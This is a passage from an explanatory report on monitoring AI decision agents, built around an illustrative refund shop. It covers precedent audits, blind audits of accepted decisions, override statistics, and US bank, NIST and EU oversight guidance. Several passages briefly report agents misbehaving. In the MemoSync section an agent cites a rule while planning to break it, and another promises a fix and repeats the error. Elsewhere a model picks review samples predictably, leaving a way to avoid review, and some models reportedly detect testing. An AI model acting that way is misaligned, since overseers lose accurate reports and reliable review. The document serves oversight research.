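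Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built *MemoSync*, a tool that separates some of these measures for coding agents. They first interviewed 12 developers, 11 of whom said they couldn't tell whether the agent had used, ignored or misapplied a particular stored item. One developer had asked an agent why it hadn't followed his instructions. The agent apologised, promised to fix the problem and made the same mistake again.

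In MemoSync, the agent cites each stored item it relies on as it writes. When it finishes, an audit gives every item the agent received one of four verdicts: the item *shaped* the work, the agent *violated* it, it was *not applicable*, or it had *no visible effect*. A label shows whether the verdict rests on the agent's citations ("self-reported") or on a separate reading of the whole exchange ("audit-found").

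The paper's worked example shows why the label matters. A programmer is adding card payments to an online shop. One stored item requires the server to recompute each order total instead of trusting the figure the customer's browser sends. The agent cites this item while saying it will read the total from the browser's request. A citation count would record that as a use of the rule, even though the agent plans to break it. Later, the agent breaks another rule, which requires prices in whole cents, by entering 12.5 instead of 1250, and this time the audit finds the violation.

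Zhang and colleagues compared MemoSync with an automatic memory and a shared text file, assigning 44 people to each. MemoSync users earned 59.8 per cent of the available marks on programming tasks, compared with 47.7 per cent for the automatic memory and 51.1 per cent for the file. They also judged more accurately what the agent had applied, with ratings on a five-point scale that differed from an evaluator's by an average of 0.19 points, compared with 0.42 and 0.38 in the other groups. MemoSync users checked the memory about 70 times each, compared with seven to nine times in the other groups, but reported no more effort. However, MemoSync also helped people choose and edit what the agent remembered, so the study can't show how much the audit contributed.

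The audit is still a language model's opinion. It runs in a branch of the agent's own conversation, so it may share the agent's blind spots, much as Seymour Cash shared Claudius's. "Shaped" is supposed to mean that an item changed what the agent did, but nobody can establish that by reading the transcript. An agent that would have used whole cents anyway would produce the same transcript as one that did so because of the rule. To find out whether the rule made a difference, the operator has to run the case again without it.

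### A rising citation rate, checked by reruns

Suppose the refund agent cites a precedent in 40 per cent of decisions in January and 70 per cent in December. The rise could mean that the agent is learning from the shop's experience. To check, the manager takes 200 of each month's decisions that cited precedents and reruns each case twice, once exactly as before and once without any precedents. She needs the exact repeat because agents sometimes give different answers to the same input. Someone who doesn't know which run produced which answer then judges every case where removing the precedents changed the decision.

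The table shows January and two different Decembers that would produce the same citation rate:

| | January | December: little influence | December: harmful influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation rate | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Changed on exact repeat, of 200 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Changed without precedents, of 200 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| – right only with precedents | 22 | 4 | 9 |
| – right only without them | 5 | 4 | 28 |
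| – wrong both ways | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Net right decisions gained, of 200 | +17 | 0 | −19 |

The influence rate is 15 per cent in January, though about 3 points of that could be chance variation between runs. Among the 400 decisions a week that cite precedents, the precedents produce about 34 extra right answers. In the first December, the influence rate is 5 per cent, barely above the rate on exact repeats. The agent now routinely mentions precedents, perhaps because someone rewrote its instructions to ask for them, but the precedents make no difference to the quality of its decisions.

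In the second December, the precedents turn about three correct decisions into mistakes for each mistake they prevent. An operator who checked only the influence rate could miss this, because its rise to 20 per cent looks like good news. At 700 citing decisions a week, the shop gets about 66 more refunds wrong each week than it would without precedents. A sample of 200 leaves the size of the net loss uncertain (it could be anywhere from 4 to 15 percentage points), but leaves little doubt that the precedents do more harm than good.

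This check needs 400 extra agent runs each month but little human time. Someone has to judge only the cases where the decision changes when the precedents are removed, because if it stays the same, the precedents can't have affected whether it was right. In the worst month, there are 40 such cases.

The manager should withhold all of a case's precedents at once. If the software retrieved four similar refunds and she removes only one, the other three may keep the decision the same, so each could look useless when tested alone. She might also rerun some cases with an irrelevant precedent in place of the real one. Zhao and colleagues' result with meaningless symbols shows that the mere presence of retrieved text can affect an agent, and these reruns would separate that effect from the effect of the precedent's content. She should also include some decisions in which the agent cited no precedent,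 since an agent can follow a retrieved case without citing it.

### Old, overused and reversed precedents

A precedent that was right when the shop stored it can become harmful if the rules change. The shop can track the share of its agent's citations that refer to decisions made before the latest change to the rule that governed them, if its log records policy versions. This is more useful than the average age of the cited precedents, because a two-year-old decision may still be good if the policy hasn't changed, and a decision from last month may already be out of date.

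Deleting cases that the software seldom retrieves is a crude way to clear out old ones, but it reduced accuracy surprisingly little in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues. When the stores held only correct cases, deletion cut the patient-record store from 1,012 cases to 302 with no loss of accuracy, and the network store from 860 to 148 with a loss of 1.5 points. It may be riskier in a shop with seasonal trade, where a rule that deletes anything unused for six months would remove the Christmas cases every summer.

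The small size of those stores also suggests that an agent can get most of its benefit from a few precedents. Suppose one refund case receives 30 per cent of the shop's 700 weekly citations, and 70 others receive 1 per cent each. If *p* is each case's share of citations, a standard measure of concentration is

effective number of precedents = 1 / Σ*p*²

The effective number of cases here is 1/(0.09 + 0.007), or about 10. The agent cites 71 cases, but its citations are as concentrated as if it relied equally on ten. An error in the most-cited case could affect 210 decisions a week. But concentration also makes precedents quicker to review, because a clerk who checks that one case has checked the stated basis for all 210 decisions.

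Reversed decisions need more care because someone investigating an old refusal needs to see the decisions in force at the time, but an agent deciding a new case shouldn't follow any that the shop has since reversed. *Mem++* keeps every document whole, with its date, and relies on the answering model to determine which version applies. An investigator can restrict a search to documents written before a given date. But the search doesn't use the marks showing which documents have been replaced, so a search for a new case can return both a reversed decision and its replacement.

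Yehia and colleagues, some of whom worked for the company behind this design, tested it on 73 questions about a fictional organisation's 443 documents. On questions about replaced decisions, *Mem++* scored 67.7 per cent, ordinary document search 66.1 per cent, and Mem0, which overwrites old facts with new ones, 40.8 per cent. So overwriting the old versions did not help the model give the current answer, at least in this test. But even the best system lost about a third of the marks, which is too many for a shop to rely on the agent to notice that a decision is out of date. Software could exclude reversed decisions from searches for live cases, or always show the reversal with them.

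The shop should also count how often its agent cites a decision that had already been reversed. Unless the agent cited the decision to reject it, each such citation means that either the search or the record of reversals failed. The agent did nothing wrong if in August it followed a July decision that the shop later reversed. But if the shop reversed that decision because it had been a mistake from the beginning, the August customers may deserve their money back. If the log includes citations, the shop can find many of these customers.

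Few systems seem ready for this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and found more research on storing and retrieving that information than on revising or undoing it. It warns that a months-old summary can override fresh evidence because the summary matches the search better. It also describes how information from deleted records can survive in material derived from them. In the refund shop, a clerk might delete a mistaken decision about cracked kettles while the lesson the software drew from it stays in memory.

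### When the agent cites itself

Many precedents in an automated process will be the agent's own earlier decisions. If nobody checks them, an agent that mistakenly refuses a refund in March can store that refusal and use it in April to justify refusing a similar request. It can then store the second refusal too, so that by May it can find two precedents for the same mistake.

A simple model shows how much this depends on review. Suppose the refund agent follows a precedent in a share *k* of cases and is wrong in a share *b* of the cases it decides without one. A share *w* of the precedents are wrong, and following one of those always gives a wrong answer. Even a right precedent doesn't fit the new case in a share *m* of cases. The agent's error rate is then

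*e* = (1 − *k*)·*b* + *k*·[*w* + (1 − *w*)·*m*]

The shop replaces its precedents each month with the previous month's final decisions, after clerks have corrected the errors they caught. If the clerks catch a share *d* of the agent's errors and never overrule a right answer, *w* is last month's error rate multiplied by 1 − *d*. With *k* at 70 per cent, *b* at 10 per cent and *m* at 2 per cent, the process settles at these rates:

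| Share of errors that clerks catch | Agent's error rate | Errors that reach customers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| 35% | 7.9% | 5.2% |
| None | 14.0% | 14.0% |

When careful clerks review its decisions, precedents halve the agent's error rate, because each month it copies answers that people have corrected. Without review, precedents raise the error rate above the 10 per cent that the agent would have without them. The extra errors arise when the agent applies a correct precedent to a case it doesn't fit, then stores the result as a new precedent. If every correct precedent fitted the new case, the error rate without review would settle at exactly 10 per cent.

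The damage is also delayed. If the careful clerks stop checking, the error rate stays at 5.1 per cent in the first month because the agent is still using precedents they corrected. It then rises to 7.9, 9.8 and 11.1 per cent over the next three months. A manager who tests the agent one month after ending review would find no loss of accuracy.

Other measures may improve while a mistake spreads. The citation rate rises because the agent finds a close match for more requests as its store grows. Confidence based on repeated runs can rise too, since the agent reads the same wrong precedent in every run.

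The shop can interrupt the loop by recording who made each stored decision and who, if anyone, checked it, and letting the agent retrieve only checked decisions. A clerk's click on "accept" shouldn't count as a check by itself. Blind-audited decisions are safer precedents, though there will be far fewer of them. If the shop needs the unreviewed cases too, it can at least plot the share of citations that go to them.

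It can also trace each chain of citations back to its first decision. For example, an agent might retrieve four refusals for dented toasters that all lead back to one unreviewed refusal in March. The four are only as reliable as that first refusal, even though they look like settled practice. A clerk could check the first refusal in five minutes.

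## What bank, US federal and EU guidance asks operators to monitor

Banks, public bodies and firms that use AI for sensitive decisions have official guidance to consider, but it asks for less than they might expect. US bank supervisors gave direct advice on overrides in 2011, but their replacement guidance of April 2026 doesn't mention overrides or cover AI agents. A US federal report on monitoring AI lists unsolved problems instead of giving instructions, and the EU has postponed its logging and oversight duties until at least December 2027.

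### Overriding a credit score in two directions

A credit score ranks loan applicants by how likely they are to repay. The bank picks a cutoff and normally lends only to people who score above it, but a loan officer can override the score. In a low-side override, she approves someone below the cutoff, perhaps because he has just started a well-paid job that isn't in his credit file. In a high-side override, she refuses someone above it, perhaps because his payslips look forged.

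A bank should count approvals below its credit model's cutoff separately from refusals above it. Suppose 10,000 people apply in a year, and officers approve 200 who scored below the cutoff and refuse 300 who scored above it. The override rate is 5 per cent. The next year the bank presses its officers to lend more, and out of another 10,000 applicants they approve 400 below the cutoff and refuse 100 above it. The override rate is still 5 per cent, but the bank has approved twice as many applicants who scored below the cutoff.

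Low-side and high-side overrides also leave different evidence. The bank will eventually learn whether the 200 low-side borrowers repaid. It has no repayment record for the 300 high-side applicants it refused, though credit bureau data may show how some of them handled loans from other lenders.

Suppose the model predicts that 10 per cent of borrowers exactly at the cutoff will default, and 15 per cent of the 200 low-side borrowers. The bank should respond differently depending on how many of the 200 actually default:

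| Defaults among the 200 | Default rate | Likely explanation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6% | Officers noticed something that the score leaves out | Find out what it was and revise the model |
| 30 | 15% | Officers chose no better than the score would have | Ask why they are overriding at all |
| 48 | 24% | Officers picked worse borrowers than the score implied | Restrict who can override |

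### How supervisors came to treat overrides as evidence

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 1997), which supervises national banks, warned that excessive overrides could undermine a credit scoring model. According to American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models*, part of the concern was fairness, since a bank that overrides often may not apply the same criteria to every applicant. A bank could still use overrides to expand one kind of lending, as long as it applied them evenly.

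By 2011 supervisors also saw overrides as evidence about the model. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7 and issued jointly with the OCC, described overrides as a sign that in some respect "the model is not performing as intended or has limitations". It told banks to document overrides, look into the reasons for them and track how the overridden decisions turned out. A high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved the results, often meant that the model needed revision or redevelopment. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017, and the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) is a copy of that version.

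Improved results are the stronger evidence. They correspond to the top row of the table, where officers have information that the model lacks. A high override rate alone could mean that the model is poor or that officers are ignoring good advice, as the job and loan professionals did in the European Commission's experiment. That is presumably why the agencies wanted banks to examine the reasons for overrides as well as the rate.

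Neither sign would reveal a reviewer who has stopped looking, as happened in the refund shop's bad year. The agencies came closer to this problem when they discussed how users challenge a model. They warned that users are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and may think a model is safe just because its results look favourable. A loan officer paid by volume, for example, has much more reason to contest refusals than approvals. The agencies therefore also wanted criticism from people outside the business line who have the expertise to find faults and enough standing to get them fixed.

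Examiners can also check whether a bank tracks how overrides turn out. FDIC (2024) tells examiners to expect a bank's management to review reports on its credit scoring models, "including the performance of overrides".

### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) contains no passage on overrides. It also omits SR 11-7's warning about one-sided challenges from users and its expectation that banks review every model at least once a year.

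They kept outcomes analysis (comparing a model's outputs with what later happened) and monitoring for changes in products, customers and markets. In practice, a bank can't do outcomes analysis properly without recording overrides. If an officer approves an applicant the model would have refused, and the applicant repays, the loan counts against the model, but a bank that records only the final approval would count it in the model's favour.

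SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism just for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

They also excluded generative and agentic AI from the model guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving", and left each bank to work out suitable controls through its ordinary risk management. So the guidance stops applying when a lender replaces its scoring model with an AI agent, even if the agent makes the same decisions about the same applicants.

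The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, also withdrew the 1997 guidance on credit scoring. According to the bulletin, the agencies planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" on how banks use AI, including agents, but they don't appear to have done so by early October. In the meantime, a bank can still follow the 2011 advice, which would suit an AI agent as well as a credit score, provided the bank also measures how many errors its staff miss.

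### NIST's list of unsolved problems

Outside banking, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has tried to find out what makes it hard to monitor AI after release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, also known as NIST AI 800-4, drew on three workshops held in April and May 2025. The workshops had 33 participants from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 people from a larger NIST consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from 87 papers. The result is six categories of monitoring, shown here with examples from the refund shop:

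| Category | NIST's question | What the refund shop might track |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of decisions that a blind audit finds right |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Agent latency and outages |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and high quality? | Overrides, review time and detection rate |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Customers who try to trick the agent |
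| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Refusals that break consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups get more wrongful refusals |

Most of the measures in a decision log belong under functionality or human factors. Overrides belong under both, because they depend on the agent's errors and on the reviewer's attention. If separate teams handle the two categories, one could interpret a falling override rate as better decisions and the other as growing trust.

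Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. They list gaps in research on how people and AI systems influence each other over time, and in operators' knowledge of who their users are, what they intend and how they behave. One participant asked how to document "interpretive drift", where people change their behaviour as they get used to a system. Others thought operators underused the data their systems already collect. Pop-up surveys are a poor substitute because many users ignore them and those who answer tend to be unhappy.

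The listed gaps do not include how often human reviewers catch an agent's errors. The closest match is a participant's suggestion to track how well people and AI perform together over time.

Several of the problems listed under functionality concern drift. Operators often have no agreed starting level of performance, and no rule for how far it can fall before someone must act. Right answers arrive late, cost a lot to obtain or never arrive. An operator can compare this month's cases with last year's without knowing any right answers, and banks do this with the population stability index. But a change in the cases doesn't always mean more mistakes.

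One participant asked how measurements of drift are affected when operators act quickly on what their monitoring finds. Suppose the refund shop corrects the agent's instructions whenever an audit turns up a mistake. The error rate stays at 5 per cent from January to December, but a saved copy of January's agent gets 9 per cent of December's requests wrong. The requests have become harder for the old agent, and the corrections have made up the difference, so the shop's error rate doesn't show the change. Running the old version on a small sample of requests costs little and separates the effect of changing requests from the effect of corrections, at least until the supplier withdraws the model.

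A decision log can also have gaps that no analysis can fill. Rao and colleagues describe logs scattered across computer systems, privacy rules that prevent companies from sharing records, and staff who use personal accounts to ask AI services work questions. If a refund clerk asks an outside chatbot whether to overrule the agent, the shop's log will record an independent human decision.

### What each kind of evaluation can detect

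Live monitoring is one of four common ways to find out how an AI system performs, and each can detect problems that the others tend to miss:

| Method | What it is good at finding | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Known kinds of failure, including dangerous ones, before anyone gets hurt | Situations that the testers didn't think of |
| Live monitoring | Changes in real cases, in the agent and in how people respond to it | Errors in accepted decisions that nobody rechecks |
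| Field studies | Why people use the system as they do, and what effect it has on their work | Rare failures, and changes after the study ends |
| Incident reports | Severe or unusual harm, including harm at other organisations | How often the problem happens, and harm nobody noticed |

Testing before release is the only method that lets an operator try a dangerous case safely, and it can include rare events that might not come up in a year of real use. But Rao and colleagues point out that tests leave out much of what real users do, that an agent may answer the same request differently each time, and that some models can detect when they are being tested. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations test before release, 61 per cent had seen an agent or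 AI feature pass the tests and then cause a problem for customers in the past year. The survey didn't count the failures that tests prevented, so this figure doesn't show that testing is useless.

Logs of live decisions can show such failures as they happen, but how much they show depends on what the operator records. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives a reason to keep the agent's intermediate steps as well as its answer. In 72 per cent of the 95 failed runs it examined, the record contained evidence against the agents' mistake before the run failed. In 88 per cent of those cases, no agent acted on the evidence. A log of only inputs and final answers would show that the answer was wrong, but not that the agents already had what they needed to correct it. The shop would need a different fix if the agent had never seen the relevant photograph.

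The full record can also show that something other than the agent caused a failure. In 26 of 58 failed runs from one public collection, the model provider's content filter crashed the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. These were failed runs on benchmark tasks, so they can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

Field studies can explain behaviour that a log doesn't. An observer at the refund desk might notice that clerks accept proposals without reading them late in the afternoon, or that they consult each other before every override. A study with a comparison group can also estimate the agent's effect, as the study of the staggered rollout to customer support workers did. But studies take time to set up. One NIST workshop participant complained that organisations can take months to approve even research that is exempt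 from the usual rules on human subjects.

Incident reports let one organisation learn from another's mistakes, and they can come from customers or journalists who have no access to the log. However, they are a poor basis for counting incidents. Workshop participants said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and the public databases all use different criteria. A small harm spread over thousands of people may never be reported, because no individual can see it. If the refund agent wrongly deducts £2 from every tenth refund, an audit of a few hundred decisions will probably find the error long before anyone reports it.

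### Turning a logged failure into a test

Rao and colleagues argue that operators should use what they find after one release to inform the tests they run before the next release. In the refund shop, this could start with a single override, in which the agent refused to refund a toaster returned within the three-day grace period and a clerk gave the customer a full refund instead.

Before the shop uses the case as a test, someone other than that clerk should establish the right answer, because she may have been wrong or made a one-off exception. The shop then saves the agent's full input, including the version of the policy in force and any precedents it retrieved, and removes the customer's name and address.

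One rerun isn't enough, because a new agent that still makes the mistake one time in ten will pass it 90 per cent of the time. It would pass 20 reruns in a row about 12 per cent of the time and 30 in a row about 4 per cent. The shop should also write a few variations, such as a kettle returned two days late or a toaster returned four days late. Otherwise someone could fix only the original case by adding an instruction about toasters.

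A collection of past failures is good for checking that old mistakes haven't come back, but its pass rate is a poor measure of overall accuracy. The agent got these cases wrong, so they're harder than average, and they include only mistakes that somebody caught. The shop also needs a separate random sample of ordinary cases, including accepted ones. It can run the old and new agents on both collections before switching, much as SR 11-7 recommended testing an original and an adjusted model against the same real outcomes.

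### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union has gone further than the US agencies by making some monitoring a legal duty. Under its AI Act, adopted in 2024, most of these duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI safety components in regulated products and systems for sensitive uses such as education, asylum, criminal proceedings and assessing individuals' creditworthiness. A bank's AI credit-scoring system can therefore count as high-risk, though an online shop's refund agent probably doesn't.

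The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it:

| Article | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records events throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can oversee, override and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
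| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on its performance after it goes on the market |

Article 72's duty, called post-market monitoring, depends on customers sharing data with the seller. A company that sells a scoring system to fifty banks can't see which borrowers repaid unless the banks tell it. With data from all of them, it can notice a fault that affects too few cases at each bank for any one bank to distinguish it from chance.

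None of the duties in Articles 12 to 26 applies yet. According to ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

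Even when the duties apply, an operator could meet them with a log that contains little information about oversight. For most systems, Article 12 gives the purposes the records should serve, such as spotting risks, but doesn't list the fields to record. One of ComplexDiscovery's model essays gives the example of a company that logs who approved an action but not how long that person had it on screen, so it can't prove that the approver had time to read it. ISO/IEC 24970, a technical standard for AI logs that went to a final ballot in late August, might eventually settle some of these details.

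Six months of records is also too little to track improvement. An operator that deletes its logs after six months can't compare December with the previous January, or rerun older cases to see whether a precedent made a difference. To keep records longer, it will have to comply with rules on personal data, perhaps by removing names and keeping only a sample.

### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14 also requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find it odd that the Act names no other. Reviewers can also have the opposite bias and reject good advice because it comes from a machine, and those overrides do harm too.

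Their main objection is that the duty falls on the wrong party, or on too few parties. The provider has to make it possible for people to be aware of the bias, but the bias arises in the deployer's office, where workload, targets and job design all affect it. A provider could include a clear warning in its manual but have no influence over a bank that expects its staff to make forty decisions an hour.

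The duty would also be hard to enforce. To show that a reviewer over-relied on the machine, a court would need to know the right decision, and often nobody does. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers should be responsible for the result. Operators could help by planting errors or running blind audits, which would establish the right answer for at least a sample of decisions. Awareness is a weaker target, because a clerk can understand automation bias and still miss most of the agent's mistakes.

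### Oversight that exists only on paper

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes twelve common assumptions about oversight that are often wrong, including that reviewers have the authority and time to overrule a system and that explanations help them. The paper discusses evidence and practice, and the EDPS states that it isn't interpreting the law.

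Some of its cases show how an organisation's own practices can keep the override rate low. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that got different kinds of help. Advisers could change a person's group, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but many sent them out without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

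Explanations can also lead people to make worse decisions. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. When software recommended the wrong treatment and gave a simple explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. An operator that adds explanations to an agent's proposals should therefore expect the acceptance rate to change, and check whether people accept more wrong proposals as well as more right ones.

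The EDPS wants outside auditors to examine how far reviewers depend on the system. Its example is VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases, which the EDPS sees as a reason to doubt whether they were judging for themselves. But auditors can't tell from that figure alone, because they also need to know how often VioGén was wrong.

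Several of the EDPS's proposals would give auditors better evidence. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the system's. Two people can decide the same case without knowing each other's answer, which would work as a blind audit if neither has seen the system's answer. Organisations can also plant errors, as some do with staff who check X-ray images for threats. Software inserts realistic threats into the images at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. This keeps screeners alert and measures their detection rate, though the feedback may raise that rate during the measurement.

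Where there are too many decisions for people to review them all, the EDPS accepts sampling, with extra checks on risky or low-confidence cases. It warns that reviewers will find some mistakes only after the harm is done, and that people outside the sample get no protection. Extra checks also distort the measured error rate unless the operator corrects for them. Suppose the refund agent is wrong in 25 per cent of its 200 low-confidence decisions and 5 per cent of the other 800, or 9 per cent overall. If the shop audits 60 low-confidence decisions and 40 others, it will find about 17 errors in 100, nearly double the true rate. The shop can correct for this by weighting each group's error rate by its share of all decisions, which gives 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 5, or 9 per cent.

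### What operators report doing

Evidence on current practice is limited. Most of the 86 deployed systems that Pan and colleagues studied relied primarily on human evaluation. VentureBeat's August 2026 survey suggests that companies have become less willing to let agents work without it. VentureBeat asked 140 of its readers and panel members whether their organisations let agents change live software after automated checks alone. Plumb reports that, among organisations that deploy autonomous agents, 32 per cent already allowed this for some low-risk agents or changes and 24 per cent were building towards it. The combined share fell from 75 per cent in July to 56 per cent in August. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 per cent.

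Such a large change in one month could reflect a difference in who answered. The respondents chose to take part, and the two surveys reached separate groups. More of the August group had the final say over buying AI, although the share fell among those buyers too, from 88 to 61 per cent. The same surveys show use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rising from 31 to 59 per cent in that month, which adds to the doubt because companies don't usually adopt software so quickly. The August figures probably show the range of current practice better than the comparison with July shows a trend.

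When VentureBeat asked which kind of reliability spending would grow most over the next year, 30 per cent of respondents chose human review, 26 per cent chose tools for monitoring live systems and 21 per cent chose automated testing. The gap between human review and monitoring tools is too small to mean much.

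## A decision dashboard worked through with numbers

The refund shop's override rate fell from 9.8 to about 4.4 per cent in a year, and the manager still doesn't know whether the agent got better or the clerks largely stopped checking. She could find out with a few more measurements, most of which she can start collecting within a week. The shop's figures are illustrative, but operators can use the same method with their own numbers.

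*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, where someone corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, where someone follows totals over days or weeks and then changes the agent or the way people work with it. A dashboard is for systemic oversight. It can show that the agent needs new instructions or that each clerk has too many cases, but it won't stop an individual wrong refund.

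### What to record for each decision

| Field | What the refund shop stores | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Decision number | One number that also appears in the payment, telephone and complaints systems | Joining later events to the decision |
| Case | Message, photographs, price, and a category set before the agent runs | Separating easy cases from hard ones |
| Versions | Model, instructions (the prompt), refund policy and workflow | Matching a jump in a chart to its cause |
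| Agent's work | Answer, confidence, latency, precedents retrieved and cited | Checking calibration, and rerunning cases without precedents |
| Review | Clerk, times, evidence opened, first response | Telling a check from a click |
| Final decision | Amount, who set it, and a reason: agent error, one-off exception, new information or postponement | Counting only real disagreements |
| Outcome | Complaint, disputed payment or audit result, each with its date | Comparing decisions at the same age |
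| Test marker | Blind audit, planted error or AI-free case, and the chance of selection | Keeping tests out of the ordinary totals |

*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026) proposes a similar record for regulated companies, with the legal jurisdiction added. Sarker describes the framework as conceptual and hasn't validated it in the field, but the list of versions is worth copying as is. Suppose overrides drop on 3 March. If the log holds only the model's name, which hasn't changed since January, the manager may credit the clerks. If it holds all four versions, she would see that someone rewrote the prompt on 2 March.

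### Overrides that the log misses

Suppose the agent proposes no refund for a dented toaster and a clerk accepts. The customer later calls to complain, and another employee refunds him in full from the payment screen. The decision log shows an acceptance and the payment system shows a manual refund, but neither records an override. As Young points out, finding an override means linking a later human action to an earlier agent output, and production systems often don't record that link. *Adoption Telemetry* describes this measurement but doesn't implement it.

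The shop could count a later payment as an override if it has the same decision number, changes the amount within 30 days and doesn't depend on anything the customer supplied after the decision. The window has to stay at 30 days, because a longer one would include more reversals. If there are 20 telephone reversals a week in addition to the clerks' 43 overrides, the true override rate is 6.3 per cent. Part of the fall in the recorded rate over the year may then be due to corrections moving from one desk to another.

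Young sorts an agent's work into five states: completed without review, reviewed and accepted, overridden, escalated, or abandoned. The first two are easy to confuse at the refund shop unless the log separates them, because a proposal goes through the same way whether or not a clerk has read it.

### Auditing the decisions that clerks accepted

For a blind audit, the shop draws 400 accepted decisions at random over four weeks and gives each case file to a second clerk, hiding the agent's answer and the first clerk's response. If the second clerk's answer differs from the final decision, a senior clerk chooses between the two without knowing which is which.

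If the agent improved, about 6 in every 957 accepted decisions are wrong, so the audit should find about 3 errors. If the clerks lapsed, about 65 in 956 are wrong, and it should find about 27. For *x* errors in *n* decisions, with *p* = *x*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, a standard 95 per cent interval (Wilson's) has the limits

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

That gives 0.3 to 2.2 per cent for 3 errors and 4.7 to 9.6 per cent for 27 errors, so the audit can distinguish the two versions. It takes about 33 hours at five minutes a case. A manager who only wants to choose between these two versions could audit 100 decisions and treat three or more errors as a sign of a lapse. She would be right about 97 times in 100, whichever version she audited, but she needs the larger sample to follow a trend.

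Small error counts are somewhat unreliable because the audit itself makes mistakes. Clerks working alone are right about 90 per cent of the time, so the auditors will disagree with roughly 40 correct decisions. If the senior clerk wrongly sides with the auditor in one of every 20 such cases, the audit will record 2 errors that never happened. Those 2 make little difference to a count of 27 but a large difference to a count of 3.

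The audit also makes override accuracy usable, although by itself that measure makes the good version look worse than the bad one. If *q* is override accuracy, *O* the override rate and *r* the share of accepted decisions that the audit finds wrong, the detection rate is

*d* = *O*·*q* / [*O*·*q* + (1 − *O*)·*r*]

In the good version, clerks catch about 24 errors per thousand decisions and miss about 7, judging by the audit, so *d*, the share of errors they catch, is 77 per cent. In the bad version, they catch 35 and miss about 65, so *d* is 35 per cent. Allowing only for the audit's sampling error, *d* could be between 53 and 91 per cent in the good version and between 28 and 44 per cent in the bad one.

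Software should draw the sample, because agents are bad at choosing at random. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) told four models to send about 1 per cent of customer requests to human review, selected at random. On 1,008 requests with ordinary identifiers, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked none, Claude Sonnet 5 picked two and GPT-6 Luna picked four. GPT-6 Sol picked nine, close to the target, but it mostly chose requests with low identifiers. In a second batch it picked 17 of the 18 requests with the lowest identifiers and none of the other 990. The audit rate looked correct, but anyone who understood the rule and could set the identifier could avoid review. When the researchers supplied a random number with each request, all four models followed it almost perfectly.

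The shop can supplement a small human audit by having a language model score every decision. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends random human auditing as the default wherever there is a budget for it, because its validity depends on a sampling plan that the evaluator controls. Suppose the model marks 4 per cent of all accepted decisions as wrong. Among the 400 that people also audited, it marks 15 as wrong and people find 27. The model therefore undercounts by 12 in 400, or 3 percentage points, and adding these to the 4 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 7 per cent. This method gives the right answer on average even if the model's scores are inaccurate, though inaccurate scores can make the estimate noisier than one from the audit alone.

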